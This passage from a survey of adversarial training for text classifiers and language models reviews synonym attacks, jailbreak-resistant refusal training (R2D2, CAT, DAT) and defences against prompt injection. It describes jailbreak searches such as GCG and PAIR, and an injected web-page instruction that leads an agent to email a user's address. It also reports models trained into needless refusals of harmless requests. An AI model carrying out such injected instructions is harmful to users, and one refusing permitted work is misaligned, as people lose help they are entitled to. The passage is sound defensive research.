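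Adding more random texts doesn't replace a search. On IMDB, going from eight to twelve per review brought no gain, whereas choosing the one of 1,000 that was worst for the current model raised robust accuracy to 68.5%. *FreeLB* is also a strong baseline on IMDB, where it beat every offline method in less than twice the ordinary training time. It did much worse on BoolQ, and Hou and colleagues found that it gave little protection against stronger attacks on SST-2.

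Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, found a similar difference between random and searched single-character edits. They trained the text encoder of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space, to keep the vector of an altered caption close to that of the original. Their search inserts a space at up to 50 random positions, keeps the position with the highest loss, and then tries up to 50 random characters there. Training on one random edit raised accuracy under attack on news items by 9.9 points compared with no training on altered text, and training with the search raised it by 18.7 points.

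This search tries the same number of edits for every caption, whatever its length, so it can process a whole batch together. It took 3.2 seconds per batch of 128 captions, compared with 118 seconds for a stronger search called Charmer. After one epoch with a smaller encoder, the model trained with Charmer was only slightly more robust, with 60.2% accuracy under a Charmer attack compared with 59.8% for the model trained with the fast search.

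### Different searches over the same texts

A model trained against best-first search might learn to withstand only that search, so Ivgi and Berant measured accuracy under each attack separately. They included one attack they never used in training, a version of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm. The table gives the results on IMDB, with 2,000 model runs per attack.

| Training | Random draws | TextFooler | Best-first | Genetic |
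|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1% | 70.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| Offline best-first | 75.4% | 76.9% | 58.6% | 64.1% |
| Online random | 87.0% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| Online TextFooler | 81.1% | 84.2% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| Online best-first | 87.0% | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% |

Online best-first training raised accuracy under the genetic attack by 28 points on IMDB and by 18 points on BoolQ, from 52.0% to 70.3%, so the gain carries over to a different search. But its lead over online random sampling on IMDB is 10.5 points under best-first search and only 2.3 under the genetic attack. Online random sampling leaves more than 30% of the reviews vulnerable or misclassified, since best-first search found texts that the model gets wrong. The 79.0% for online best-first training is only an upper estimate, because a search unlike the one used in training might lower it.

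The overconfidence effect that Raina and colleagues described should not affect the random attack, which succeeds whenever one of the randomly drawn texts changes the predicted label, however confident the model is. Accuracy under this attack rose from 73.1% to 87.0%, so at least part of the improvement is real.

With larger budgets, best-first search and the genetic attack fooled the ordinarily trained model more often, particularly on IMDB. The robust accuracies measured with 2,000 runs are therefore too high, though Ivgi and Berant report that the ranking of the attacks did not change.

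All these attacks use the same perturbation set as training, with the same synonym lists, filters and cap, so the experiments test whether a model withstands other searches over that set. Ivgi and Berant leave robustness to other synonyms, misspellings or paraphrases to future work.

### Whether people still give the same label

Ivgi and Berant made their filters stricter than TextFooler's after finding changes that made a question unanswerable. One BoolQ passage described a car as "not available as a GMC". TextFooler changed "available" to "affordable", so readers could no longer tell whether a GMC version existed. With TextFooler's looser filters and no cap on replacements, both attacks succeeded almost every time.

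They checked the stricter set by having 25 graduate students in natural-language processing label texts from each dataset. No student saw more than one version of the same text. The table gives the students' accuracy.

| Dataset | Original | Random replacements | Best-first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| BoolQ | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| IMDB | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |

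Random replacements hardly affected the students' accuracy, but texts from the attack lowered it slightly on every dataset. A search for high loss tends to find the errors that the filters let through, because a text whose meaning has changed often has a high loss under its old label. The study used only 50 to 100 examples per dataset, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimate from human ratings of individual word replacements that 96% to 99% of the texts from four attacks on BERT do not preserve the original meaning. This doesn't imply that nearly all the labels were wrong, because a change in meaning doesn't always change the correct label. Training on data similar to the attacks prevented many of the adversarial examples, and an additional processing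 step brought the attacks' success rates below 5%.

### A2T: a cheaper attack before every epoch

Yoo and Qi's method, A2T (Attacking to Training), replaces one word at a time and never revises an earlier replacement. It saves computation on ranking the words and on checking their meaning. A2T ranks words using gradients instead of TextFooler's deletions. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding and scores the word by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. One forward and backward pass gives the whole ranking. The search then takes each word in turn, tries up to 20 synonyms, and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label, stopping when the predicted label changes.

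A2T compares meanings with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, instead of the Universal Sentence Encoder. The Universal Sentence Encoder can take up 9 GB of graphics memory, and DistilBERT needs about a tenth as much. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler, 8,760 with TextFooler using the gradient ranking, and 5,988 with A2T.

Even at six seconds per review, attacking all 20,000 reviews in Yoo and Qi's training set once would take 33 hours. During training, they limit each attack to 200 model runs and aim to generate adversarial examples equal to 20% of the data, or 4,000 reviews per epoch. They train for one ordinary epoch and three adversarial ones. In a test on IMDB with shares from 0% to 100%, 20% gave the most robust model.

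Failed attacks are skipped, so the target number of adversarial examples becomes harder to reach as the model improves. The A2T attack succeeded on 42.9% of IMDB test reviews against ordinarily trained BERT, but on only 12.7% against BERT trained with A2T. At the lower rate, attacking all 20,000 training reviews would produce only about 2,500 adversarial examples.

The next table shows attack success rates against BERT after ordinary training and after A2T training. BAE takes its candidates from a masked language model.

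| Attack | IMDB | Film-review snippets | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

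Unlike Ivgi and Berant's evaluation, this one includes attacks with other candidate lists and looser filters. A2T training protected well against A2T itself on every dataset. Against the other attacks, it helped noticeably on IMDB but usually changed the success rate by only a few points elsewhere. The large drops for particle swarm on IMDB and Yelp may be partly due to the limit of 5,000 model runs. In Yoo and colleagues' comparison, this search needed more than 60,000 runs per success on Yelp reviews with the same kind of candidate list.

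Yoo and Qi also tested the new model on 1,000 TextFooler texts that had fooled the ordinarily trained BERT on IMDB. The new model classified 94% of them correctly, but a new TextFooler attack on it succeeded 66% of the time. Accuracy on adversarial examples made against another model can therefore greatly overstate a model's robustness.

A2T training slightly raised accuracy on unaltered text in six of eight cases, for example from 93.97% to 94.49% for BERT on IMDB. A variant that took its replacement words from a masked language model lowered accuracy on unaltered text in all eight cases. Yoo and Qi suggest that these words more often change the meaning, so the model trains on incorrect labels.

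*SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) later tested A2T on film-review snippets and found no improvement for BERT. Accuracy under TextFooler was 13.8% with and without A2T, and accuracy under PWWS fell from 21.2% to 18.0%. This agrees with the small changes in Yoo and Qi's results for the same data. Generating the A2T examples and training on them took about nine times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.4 times for offline augmentation with TextFooler.

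Formento and colleagues improved accuracy under TextFooler's attack by changing how the model used TextFooler's examples in training. Accuracy under attack was 11.8% when the examples were added to the training data. Adding a penalty on the difference between the model's internal representations of original and altered texts raised it to 39.0%. Both methods used examples from TextFooler, so the search isn't always the reason adversarial training works poorly. They did not generate new examples for every batch, and they note that this may have limited their results.

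### People searching with a substitution tool

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used people to search for adversarial examples. A language model added one sentence to each three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier had to reject every added sentence that introduced an injury. The classifier was a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. Any injurious continuation that the classifier accepted counted as an adversarial example, even if it was not a small change to a given text. The search therefore covered far more texts than a synonym search, but people had to check each label.

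Ziegler and colleagues trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts with continuations. They then attacked it in three rounds, each time training a new classifier on all the examples collected so far. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased such examples, producing 12,514 more. In the third, contractors rewrote texts with a tool, adding 4,904.

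The tool highlighted the tokens whose embeddings had the largest gradients. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool listed replacements from a masked language model, sorted by how much each lowered the classifier's injury score. A2T also used gradients to find positions and model runs to rank words, but here the contractor made the choice and could also rewrite the text freely. The contractor's task was to bring the score below a threshold while keeping the injury in the text.

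Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as the attacker, but no program could reliably detect whether a text described an injury, so they rewarded the attacker for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often disagreed because one had wrongly rejected a harmless text, and the attacker's texts became repetitive.

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find one adversarial example:

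| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The contractors' later examples also seemed less severe. One of the worst against the baseline mentioned the loss of a character's only hand, while one of the worst against the final classifier only implied that the character's father had died. This is weak evidence, though, because a single researcher judged only ten examples per classifier.

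Training did not measurably reduce failures on ordinary text. Among 100,033 randomly drawn texts, 2,447 described injuries, and the baseline and final classifiers each missed two of these, too few to show a difference between them. Both missed so few because they used a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless texts.

Redwood Research, which ran the project, reassessed it in September 2022 and concluded that it had fallen well short of its aim of eliminating failures. Using the tool, a researcher had found a continuation in only about 40 minutes that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and that the final classifier accepted, giving it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases because their instructions rewarded low scores rather than severe injuries.

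The classifier had also failed to learn from many of the examples. At a 50% threshold, it labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as safe, although most of them described injuries. Redwood Research attributed this to the model's small size and suspected that much of the measured gain came from recognising signs typical of the contractors' rewrites. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep using the same simple tricks. In hindsight, Redwood Research recommended many small rounds of attack and retraining, so that a trick would stop working soon after someone found it.

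## Discrete search or embedding attacks for large language models, 2024 to 2026

Unlike Redwood Research's classifier, which only had to accept or reject a text, a chat model writes whole answers, and its developers want it to refuse harmful requests however a user phrases them. An adversarial example for such a model, usually called a jailbreak, is a version of a harmful request that the model answers instead of refusing. In 2024, two groups made the search for jailbreaks part of training. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues searched for real tokens to add to the request. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues searched among embeddings, which takes far less computation.

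### The objective for refusal training

Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $r$ and a target $t$, which is a harmful answer that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the permitted version of the request that makes the target most likely,

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x' \in S(x)} \log p_\theta(t \mid x'),$$

and the trainer minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,r,t)}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x^{*}) + \log p_\theta(t \mid x^{*})\big]\ -\ \mathbb{E}_{(u,a)}\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid u)\big].$$

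The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the target less likely. The third trains on ordinary requests $u$ with good answers $a$, because otherwise the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

The attacker maximises only one part of the loss, so this is not quite a min-max problem. Suppose one version of a request gives the target a probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.5, while another gives them 0.15 and 0.01. The attacker picks the first because the target is more likely there. But the two adversarial terms add up to −0.92 on the first version and 2.71 on the second, so the model isn't trained on the worse case. Danskin's theorem therefore doesn't apply, even if the search is perfect. Xhonneux and colleagues left a second attack, aimed at making the refusal unlikely, to future work because of the extra computation.

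The perturbation set also changes: in a suffix attack, $S(x)$ contains every text formed by adding a fixed number of tokens to the end of the request, with no synonym lists or similarity filters. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain that the prompt matters only as a trigger for harmful output, so the attack need not preserve its meaning. Evaluators therefore check the answer instead of the input, and the model has to generate that answer first. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the generated answer alone could change measured attack success rates by up to 30%, and fixed it at 512 tokens.

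A search can't generate and judge an answer for every candidate, so it scores each one by the probability of $t$, which takes one model run. But a model that is unlikely to write $t$ may still write a harmful answer in other words.

### R2D2: a pool of suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues used GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack from 2023, as their inner search. Each step computes first-order scores for token replacements in the suffix, runs the model on a sample of the promising ones and keeps the best. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for five steps, or 513 forward passes per step. A full attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

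An earlier experiment had avoided this computation by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, much like offline augmentation, and found no benefit. Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), instead keeps a pool of 180 attack texts and continues to improve them as the model changes:

1. Draw eight texts from the pool.
2. Improve each by five GCG steps against the current model.
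3. Update the model on these texts and on ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied.

*TAVAT* reuses stored embedding perturbations in a similar way. R2D2 runs 20,000 GCG steps over 500 updates. Allowing for resets, each starting text gets about 40 steps on average, far fewer than in a full attack. Training took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight A100s), while running 4,000 full attacks from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

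Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B, an open language model. GCG then succeeded against it in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, which had been the most resistant models. Every other attack they tried also succeeded less often against the R2D2 model than against Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base without adversarial training. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model.

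The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request and revises it based on the answers. PAIR still succeeded in 40% of Xhonneux and colleagues' tests of the R2D2 model.

They also found that the model had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, as most of the harmful requests in its training data were. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it also answered a harmful request when it was phrased politely. Common benchmarks had missed the unnecessary refusals because they test models without the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message.

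### Moving the search to embeddings

In continuous adversarial training (CAT), Xhonneux and colleagues add a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request, leaving the tokens themselves unchanged. Each $\delta_i$ has length at most $\epsilon$, which they set to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of an embedding. Ten gradient steps adjust these vectors to make the harmful target more likely, and the model then trains on the perturbed request.

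CAT also changes how the loss discourages the target. R2D2 uses $-\log(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x^{*}))$, which is almost zero unless the whole target is likely. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each token of a 20-token target, the whole target has a probability of about one in a million, so this term has almost no effect. CAT uses $\log p_\theta(t \mid x^{*})$, which continues to fall as the target becomes less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cutoff to keep training from lowering this term too far.

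A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model under attack with the original model $p_0$ on the unperturbed request:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(t \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(t \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is lowest at $h = 2$, where the odds of the refusal over the target are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times those of the original model. Going further raises the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything. (The printed objective has an extra minus sign, which would push $h$ away from this value.)

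CAPO and CAT each use ten forward and ten backward passes to produce one adversarial example, compared with 2,570 passes for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues report 299 times fewer passes over the whole training run, which matches their figures for CAPO; their figures for CAT give 708 times fewer. Both ratios assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report only 500. At the measured 3.2 seconds per update, CAT's 780 updates take about 42 minutes on one A100, compared with R2D2's reported 128 processor-hours. This comparison is also inexact, because CAT trains only small added matrices instead of the full model.

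Both methods made most models harder to attack with real tokens. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded in 10% of cases after CAT and 40% after R2D2. No attack in the main evaluation succeeded against Phi-3-Mini after CAPO training, but with only 40 test requests, a true success rate of 7% is still plausible. Fine-tuning without the embedding attack did not improve robustness. Training with one attack step worked about as well as training with ten, but on images, one-step training had failed against stronger attacks.

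Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four versions of one model.

Results varied more in later tests. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) retrained models with the public code and attacked them with GCG, again on 40 requests. The table gives the success rates.

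| Model | Before | After CAT | After CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 77.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 32.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 22.5% | not reported |

CAT helped a great deal on the two weakest models, but not on the two Llama models. GCG's success rate was only 2.5% against a previously released CAT version of Llama 3, 20 points lower than against the retrained version. Because retraining can make such a large difference, gains of a few points on this benchmark are weak evidence.

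### Embeddings that match no token

The region that CAT searches, like the small balls that *FreeLB* searches, probably contains no altered text. A suffix also adds positions to the request, which CAT does not. The highest loss in CAT's region is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss a suffix can cause.

An effective embedding may also have no token with the same effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, found a single embedding that kept a reasoning model from finishing its answer. When they replaced it with the embedding of the nearest token, the attack loss returned to about its level before optimisation. The attack still worked after small changes to the embedding, but the nearest token was too far away. Adding noise during optimisation to make the attack work over a wider region didn't solve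 the problem, and neither did periodically rounding to real tokens.

There may therefore be no real token near an effective embedding. But this experiment concerned endless reasoning rather than harmful answers, and it tested only nearby tokens, so a distant token or a longer sequence might still have worked.

### Theory for short suffixes and embedding attacks

Two theoretical results suggest why a model can resist attacks that are stronger than or different from those it trained on. Both replace the chat model with a linear transformer that learns from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains $N$ vectors $x_i$ with labels $y_i = w^\top x_i$, followed by one more vector whose label the model must predict. The weights $w$ differ between prompts, so the model must infer them from the examples. A suffix attack changes the last $M$ vectors, each by at most a distance $\rho$.

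Fu, Ding and Wang (2025) studied how long the suffixes used in training need to be. As Zhang, Birrell and colleagues summarise the result, the suffix length a model can resist grows with the square of the length used in training, so doubling the training length would quadruple the length resisted. If this carries over to chat models, the inner search can work on far fewer positions than an attacker may use. But the theorem gives only the rate of growth, and it covers an attacker who moves vectors by a limited distance, whereas an attacker on a chat model chooses arbitrary tokens.

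Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, added an embedding matrix $W$ to this model. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by at most $\epsilon$, while the test attack still changes the last $M$ input vectors. They prove that the expected loss under attack is at most of the order of

$$\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} + 1,$$

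where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which describe how much it stretches vectors in different directions.

If both singular values of a small matrix are 1, the ratio $\sum_i \sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4)$ is 2 without training perturbations ($\epsilon = 0$) and 1 with $\epsilon = 1$. If the singular values are 2 and 0.5, the ratio falls from 257 to about 15. In both cases a larger $\epsilon$ lowers the bound, which is how Fu and Wang explain why embedding attacks help.

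The explanation is incomplete because it uses the singular values of the trained matrix, which may change with $\epsilon$. A smaller upper bound on the loss also doesn't prove that the loss is smaller. The theorem covers a simplified training loss and a test attack that moves real-valued vectors, so it doesn't explain how training on vectors between tokens protects against attacks restricted to actual tokens.

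The example also shows that very unequal singular values make the bound worse. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the variance of these values to CAT and call the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models with six attacks. The table shows results for two of the attacks and the win rate, which is how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers over an older model's on ordinary requests. Arrows show the change from CAT to ER-CAT.

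| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate before either | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% → 16.4% | 7.8% → 16.0% | 76.9% | 36.7% → 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4% → 7.6% | 12.2% → 16.2% | 91.0% | 15.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% → 15.6% | 13.4% → 4.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% → 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% → 2.4% | 5.0% → 3.8% | 86.0% | 45.7% → 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% → 16.8% | 15.2% → 13.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% → 74.1% |
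| Gemma 2B | 18.0% → 16.0% | 4.4% → 3.6% | 64.0% | 41.8% → 40.4% |

Attacks succeeded less often against ER-CAT than against CAT in 18 of the 36 combinations of model and attack, and more often in 13. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT improves the trade-off between robustness and usefulness. This holds on Llama 2, where ER-CAT is more robust than CAT and almost as useful. On Vicuna, it is more useful but less robust. On Llama 3.1, it is much less useful, and it is more robust to some attacks but less robust to others.

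The comparison also changes two things at once, since ER-CAT adds a penalty and lowers the weight of CAT's adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1. The lower weight could by itself make a model more useful and less robust. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would separate the two effects, but Fu and Wang don't report one. They also found that changing the strength of the penalty had surprisingly little effect.

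Both methods made the models much less useful here. Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8% after CAT. Its attack success rates were low, but a model can also look robust because it answers everything poorly.

### Combining searches and reweighting examples

*MixAT*, by Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), uses both altered prompts and perturbed embeddings as adversarial examples. Some of the altered prompts paraphrase the whole request, which cannot be done by adding a suffix or by perturbing embeddings within a small ball. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues report that its running time is comparable to that of CAT and CAPO. In their tests on Zephyr, none of the GCG attacks succeeded against MixAT, while 15% succeeded against the released CAT model.

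Hu and colleagues tested a version that includes GCG in training. On Qwen2.5 14B, PAIR succeeded in 2% of cases, compared with 14% after CAT. But the model answered 39% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, compared with 54% after CAT and 75% before adversarial training. Some of the extra robustness may therefore come from refusing more often.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues left the inner search unchanged and altered how the trainer combines its results. The usual objective averages the losses of all examples in a batch, so a few very successful attacks can have little influence. Their method, WARDEN, gives example $i$ with loss $L_i$ the weight

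$$w_i = \frac{\exp(L_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(L_j/\tau)}.$$

A second maximisation sets the weight of each example, letting an adversary shift weight towards difficult ones. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, keeps the weights from moving too far from equal. If three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3, the fourth gets 71% of the weight with $\tau = 1$ and 29% with $\tau = 10$, compared with 25% in a plain average. The best variant recalculates $\tau$ for each batch.

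With CAPO on Mistral, this variant reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6%. The model answered 95% of 40 simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%. On Zephyr, the average success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. With CAT, the reductions were smaller, for example from 10.0% to 5.8% on Mistral.

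The results depend heavily on $\tau$. When Zhang, Birrell and colleagues held its adjustable part fixed at 5, the success rate on Mistral was 53.6%, worse than CAPO without reweighting. Reweighting can only emphasise attacks that the inner search has found, so it doesn't help with requests missing from the training data.

### Requests missing from the training data

Hu and colleagues argue that requests missing from training are now a larger problem than weak inner searches. Models trained against optimised attacks still answer some harmful requests when a user puts them in the past tense or translates them into another language. The min-max objective averages over the $N$ training examples, and even an exact inner maximum covers only the permitted versions of each request, $S(x_i)$. A better search therefore won't find a past-tense version that is outside every $S(x_i)$.

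Their method, DAT (distributional adversarial training), therefore generates new requests before the inner search begins. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing parts of a text in any order and can therefore write a request to fit a given answer. The diffusion model writes 1,000 requests for each of 100 harmful behaviours, and DAT keeps the 16 per behaviour that are best at eliciting harmful answers from the model under training. CAT then perturbs the embeddings of these 1,600 requests, here without a limit on $\epsilon$.

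The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for 100 harmful behaviours. The random attack makes many random changes to a request, and the diffusion attack uses requests written by a diffusion model. In the last column, a behaviour counts as a success if any attack succeeds, including direct requests, which have no separate column.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random | Diffusion | Any attack |
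|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| *MixAT* with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| New requests, no inner search | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

CAT and MixAT resist the first three attacks but fail against most requests from the diffusion model. Training on the new requests without inner maximisation gives the opposite result, and the random attack succeeds 88% of the time. Inner maximisation is therefore still necessary, but it can't make up for requests missing from the training data. DAT and CAT each answered 46% of the XSTest requests, compared with 66% for the original model.

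How effective the new requests were mattered more than how many there were. The model resisted the diffusion attack in 78% of cases when Hu and colleagues kept the 16 most effective requests per behaviour, and in 39% when they kept the 16 least effective. It answered harmless requests at the same rate in both cases. With only one effective request per behaviour, it resisted the attack in 46% of cases.

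They also prove that the expected loss on generated requests approximates the expected loss on real ones. If no loss exceeds $B$ and the generated and real requests for a given answer differ by at most $\eta$ on average in total variation, the expected losses differ by at most $2B\eta$. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) With $B = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the bound is 2. The theorem assumes that the diffusion model is accurate but doesn't establish how accurate it is. Keeping only the 16 most effective of 1,000 requests also changes the distribution that the theorem covers.

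DAT's largest advantage is against an attack that uses the same diffusion method that generated its training data, so part of the gain may come from training on similar requests. The main results include no tests on past-tense or translated requests, although failures on these two kinds of request motivated the method.

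## Trained attackers and query search against language models, 2025 to 2026

DAT has a language model write new requests before the inner search begins. Other methods from 2025 and 2026 use a language model to do the inner search. It writes a readable attack, then improves on it either through training or by repeatedly querying the model under attack. Several of these methods are meant to protect agents, which are language models that read web pages, emails and files and act on a user's behalf.

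### Prompt injection

In the jailbreaks described so far, the user wants something harmful. An indirect prompt injection comes from someone else, who plants an instruction in material that an honest user's agent will read. For example, a user may ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden request to email the user's address to a stranger. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) also studies direct injection, in which a user tries to override instructions from the developer who deployed the model.

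For indirect injection, $S(x)$ contains every version of the material that has attacker-written text in a permitted place. The agent should ignore a planted instruction, so the correct response is still the response to the clean material, which avoids part of the labelling problem that synonym attacks have. But planted text can also change the facts the user asked about. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, give the example of a false bug report that leads an agent to download an attacker's software without being told to. They leave such cases to future work because the right behaviour is hard to specify, and people fall for similar tricks.

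Chen and colleagues avoid gradient-guided search because it requires the model's parameters, produces unreadable strings that a filter for improbable text can catch, and takes about one GPU-minute per example even in its fastest versions. A language model can attack using only the other model's answers, and it writes text that looks ordinary. Whether it saves computation is less clear. Gradient-guided search would take about 320 GPU-hours to produce their 19,157 training examples. Their own training run took 288, not counting the attacker and judge models, which ran on Google's servers. The better argument for using a language model is that readable attacks resemble what a deployed agent will face.

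### Training attacker and defender in turn

A learned attacker becomes outdated as the defender changes, so several groups train the two in alternation:

1. Freeze the defender and update the attacker so that its attacks succeed more often.
2. Freeze the attacker and update the defender on its attacks, mixed with harmless requests.

The first step approximates the inner maximisation, and the second approximates the outer minimisation. Both steps stop before fully solving their problems, and the attacker's average success is at best a lower bound on what the worst permitted attack would achieve.

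In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) describe the ideal result of a game in which the attacker chooses a prompt and the defender replies. In that result, the defender gives its best reply to every possible prompt. They prove that such a defender never answers unsafely, provided that a safe reply such as a refusal always exists. This follows because the best reply is never worse than refusing. The proof doesn't show that training produces such a defender. A network can't set its reply to each prompt independently, and Wen and colleagues update the attacker and defender alternately because they consider the exact solution intractable.

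Most of these methods use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of the policy gradient that takes its baseline from several outputs for the same input. If $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the attacker writes four attacks for one request and only the first succeeds. The rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the advantages are 1.73 for the first attack and −0.58 for each of the others. The update makes the first attack more likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and that request contributes nothing to the update.

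A weak attacker learns slowly. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary chat model mostly refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they first trained it on examples of 20 rewriting strategies.

### What the rewards encourage

Self-RedTeam (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both attacker and defender. Wen and colleagues object that the two roles pull the shared parameters in opposite directions, so their method, MAGIC, uses two separate models. Its defender earns one reward for a safe answer and another for refusing if and only if the original request was harmful. The attacker earns the negative of the defender's total, plus a reward for using the right output format. The totals below leave out the format reward and assume that each of the defender's two rewards is worth 1 point.

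| Original request | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | 2 | −2 |

The attacker is rewarded for provoking unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, so the defender also trains on harmless requests that look suspicious. But the rewritten request keeps the original's label, and the reward doesn't check whether it is still for the same thing. If the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless one and the defender answers it, the attacker gets 0 instead of −2, and the defender loses reward even though its answer was correct. The generators trained to fool text classifiers exploited the same kind of gap in their reward.

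MAGIC also does little inner search. In the defender's phase, the attacker writes only one attack per request, so the defender doesn't train on the worst of several. Wen and colleagues report that MAGIC defends better than earlier methods with no loss of helpfulness. However, they generally used the same model, Qwen3Guard, to give rewards in training and to judge safety afterwards, so the defender may partly have learned to produce whatever Qwen3Guard rates as safe.

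Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, do check the rewritten request. In their method, AdvGRPO, GPT-4.1 scores whether the attacker's prompt is coherent and still pursues the harmful objective. It also scores how fully the defender's answer meets that objective. On harmful requests, the defender receives one minus the score for its answer. On harmless requests, it receives a helpfulness score. AdvGRPO normalises each kind of reward separately before adding them, so that a reward that varies a lot doesn't outweigh one that varies little.

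### How robust the co-trained defenders became

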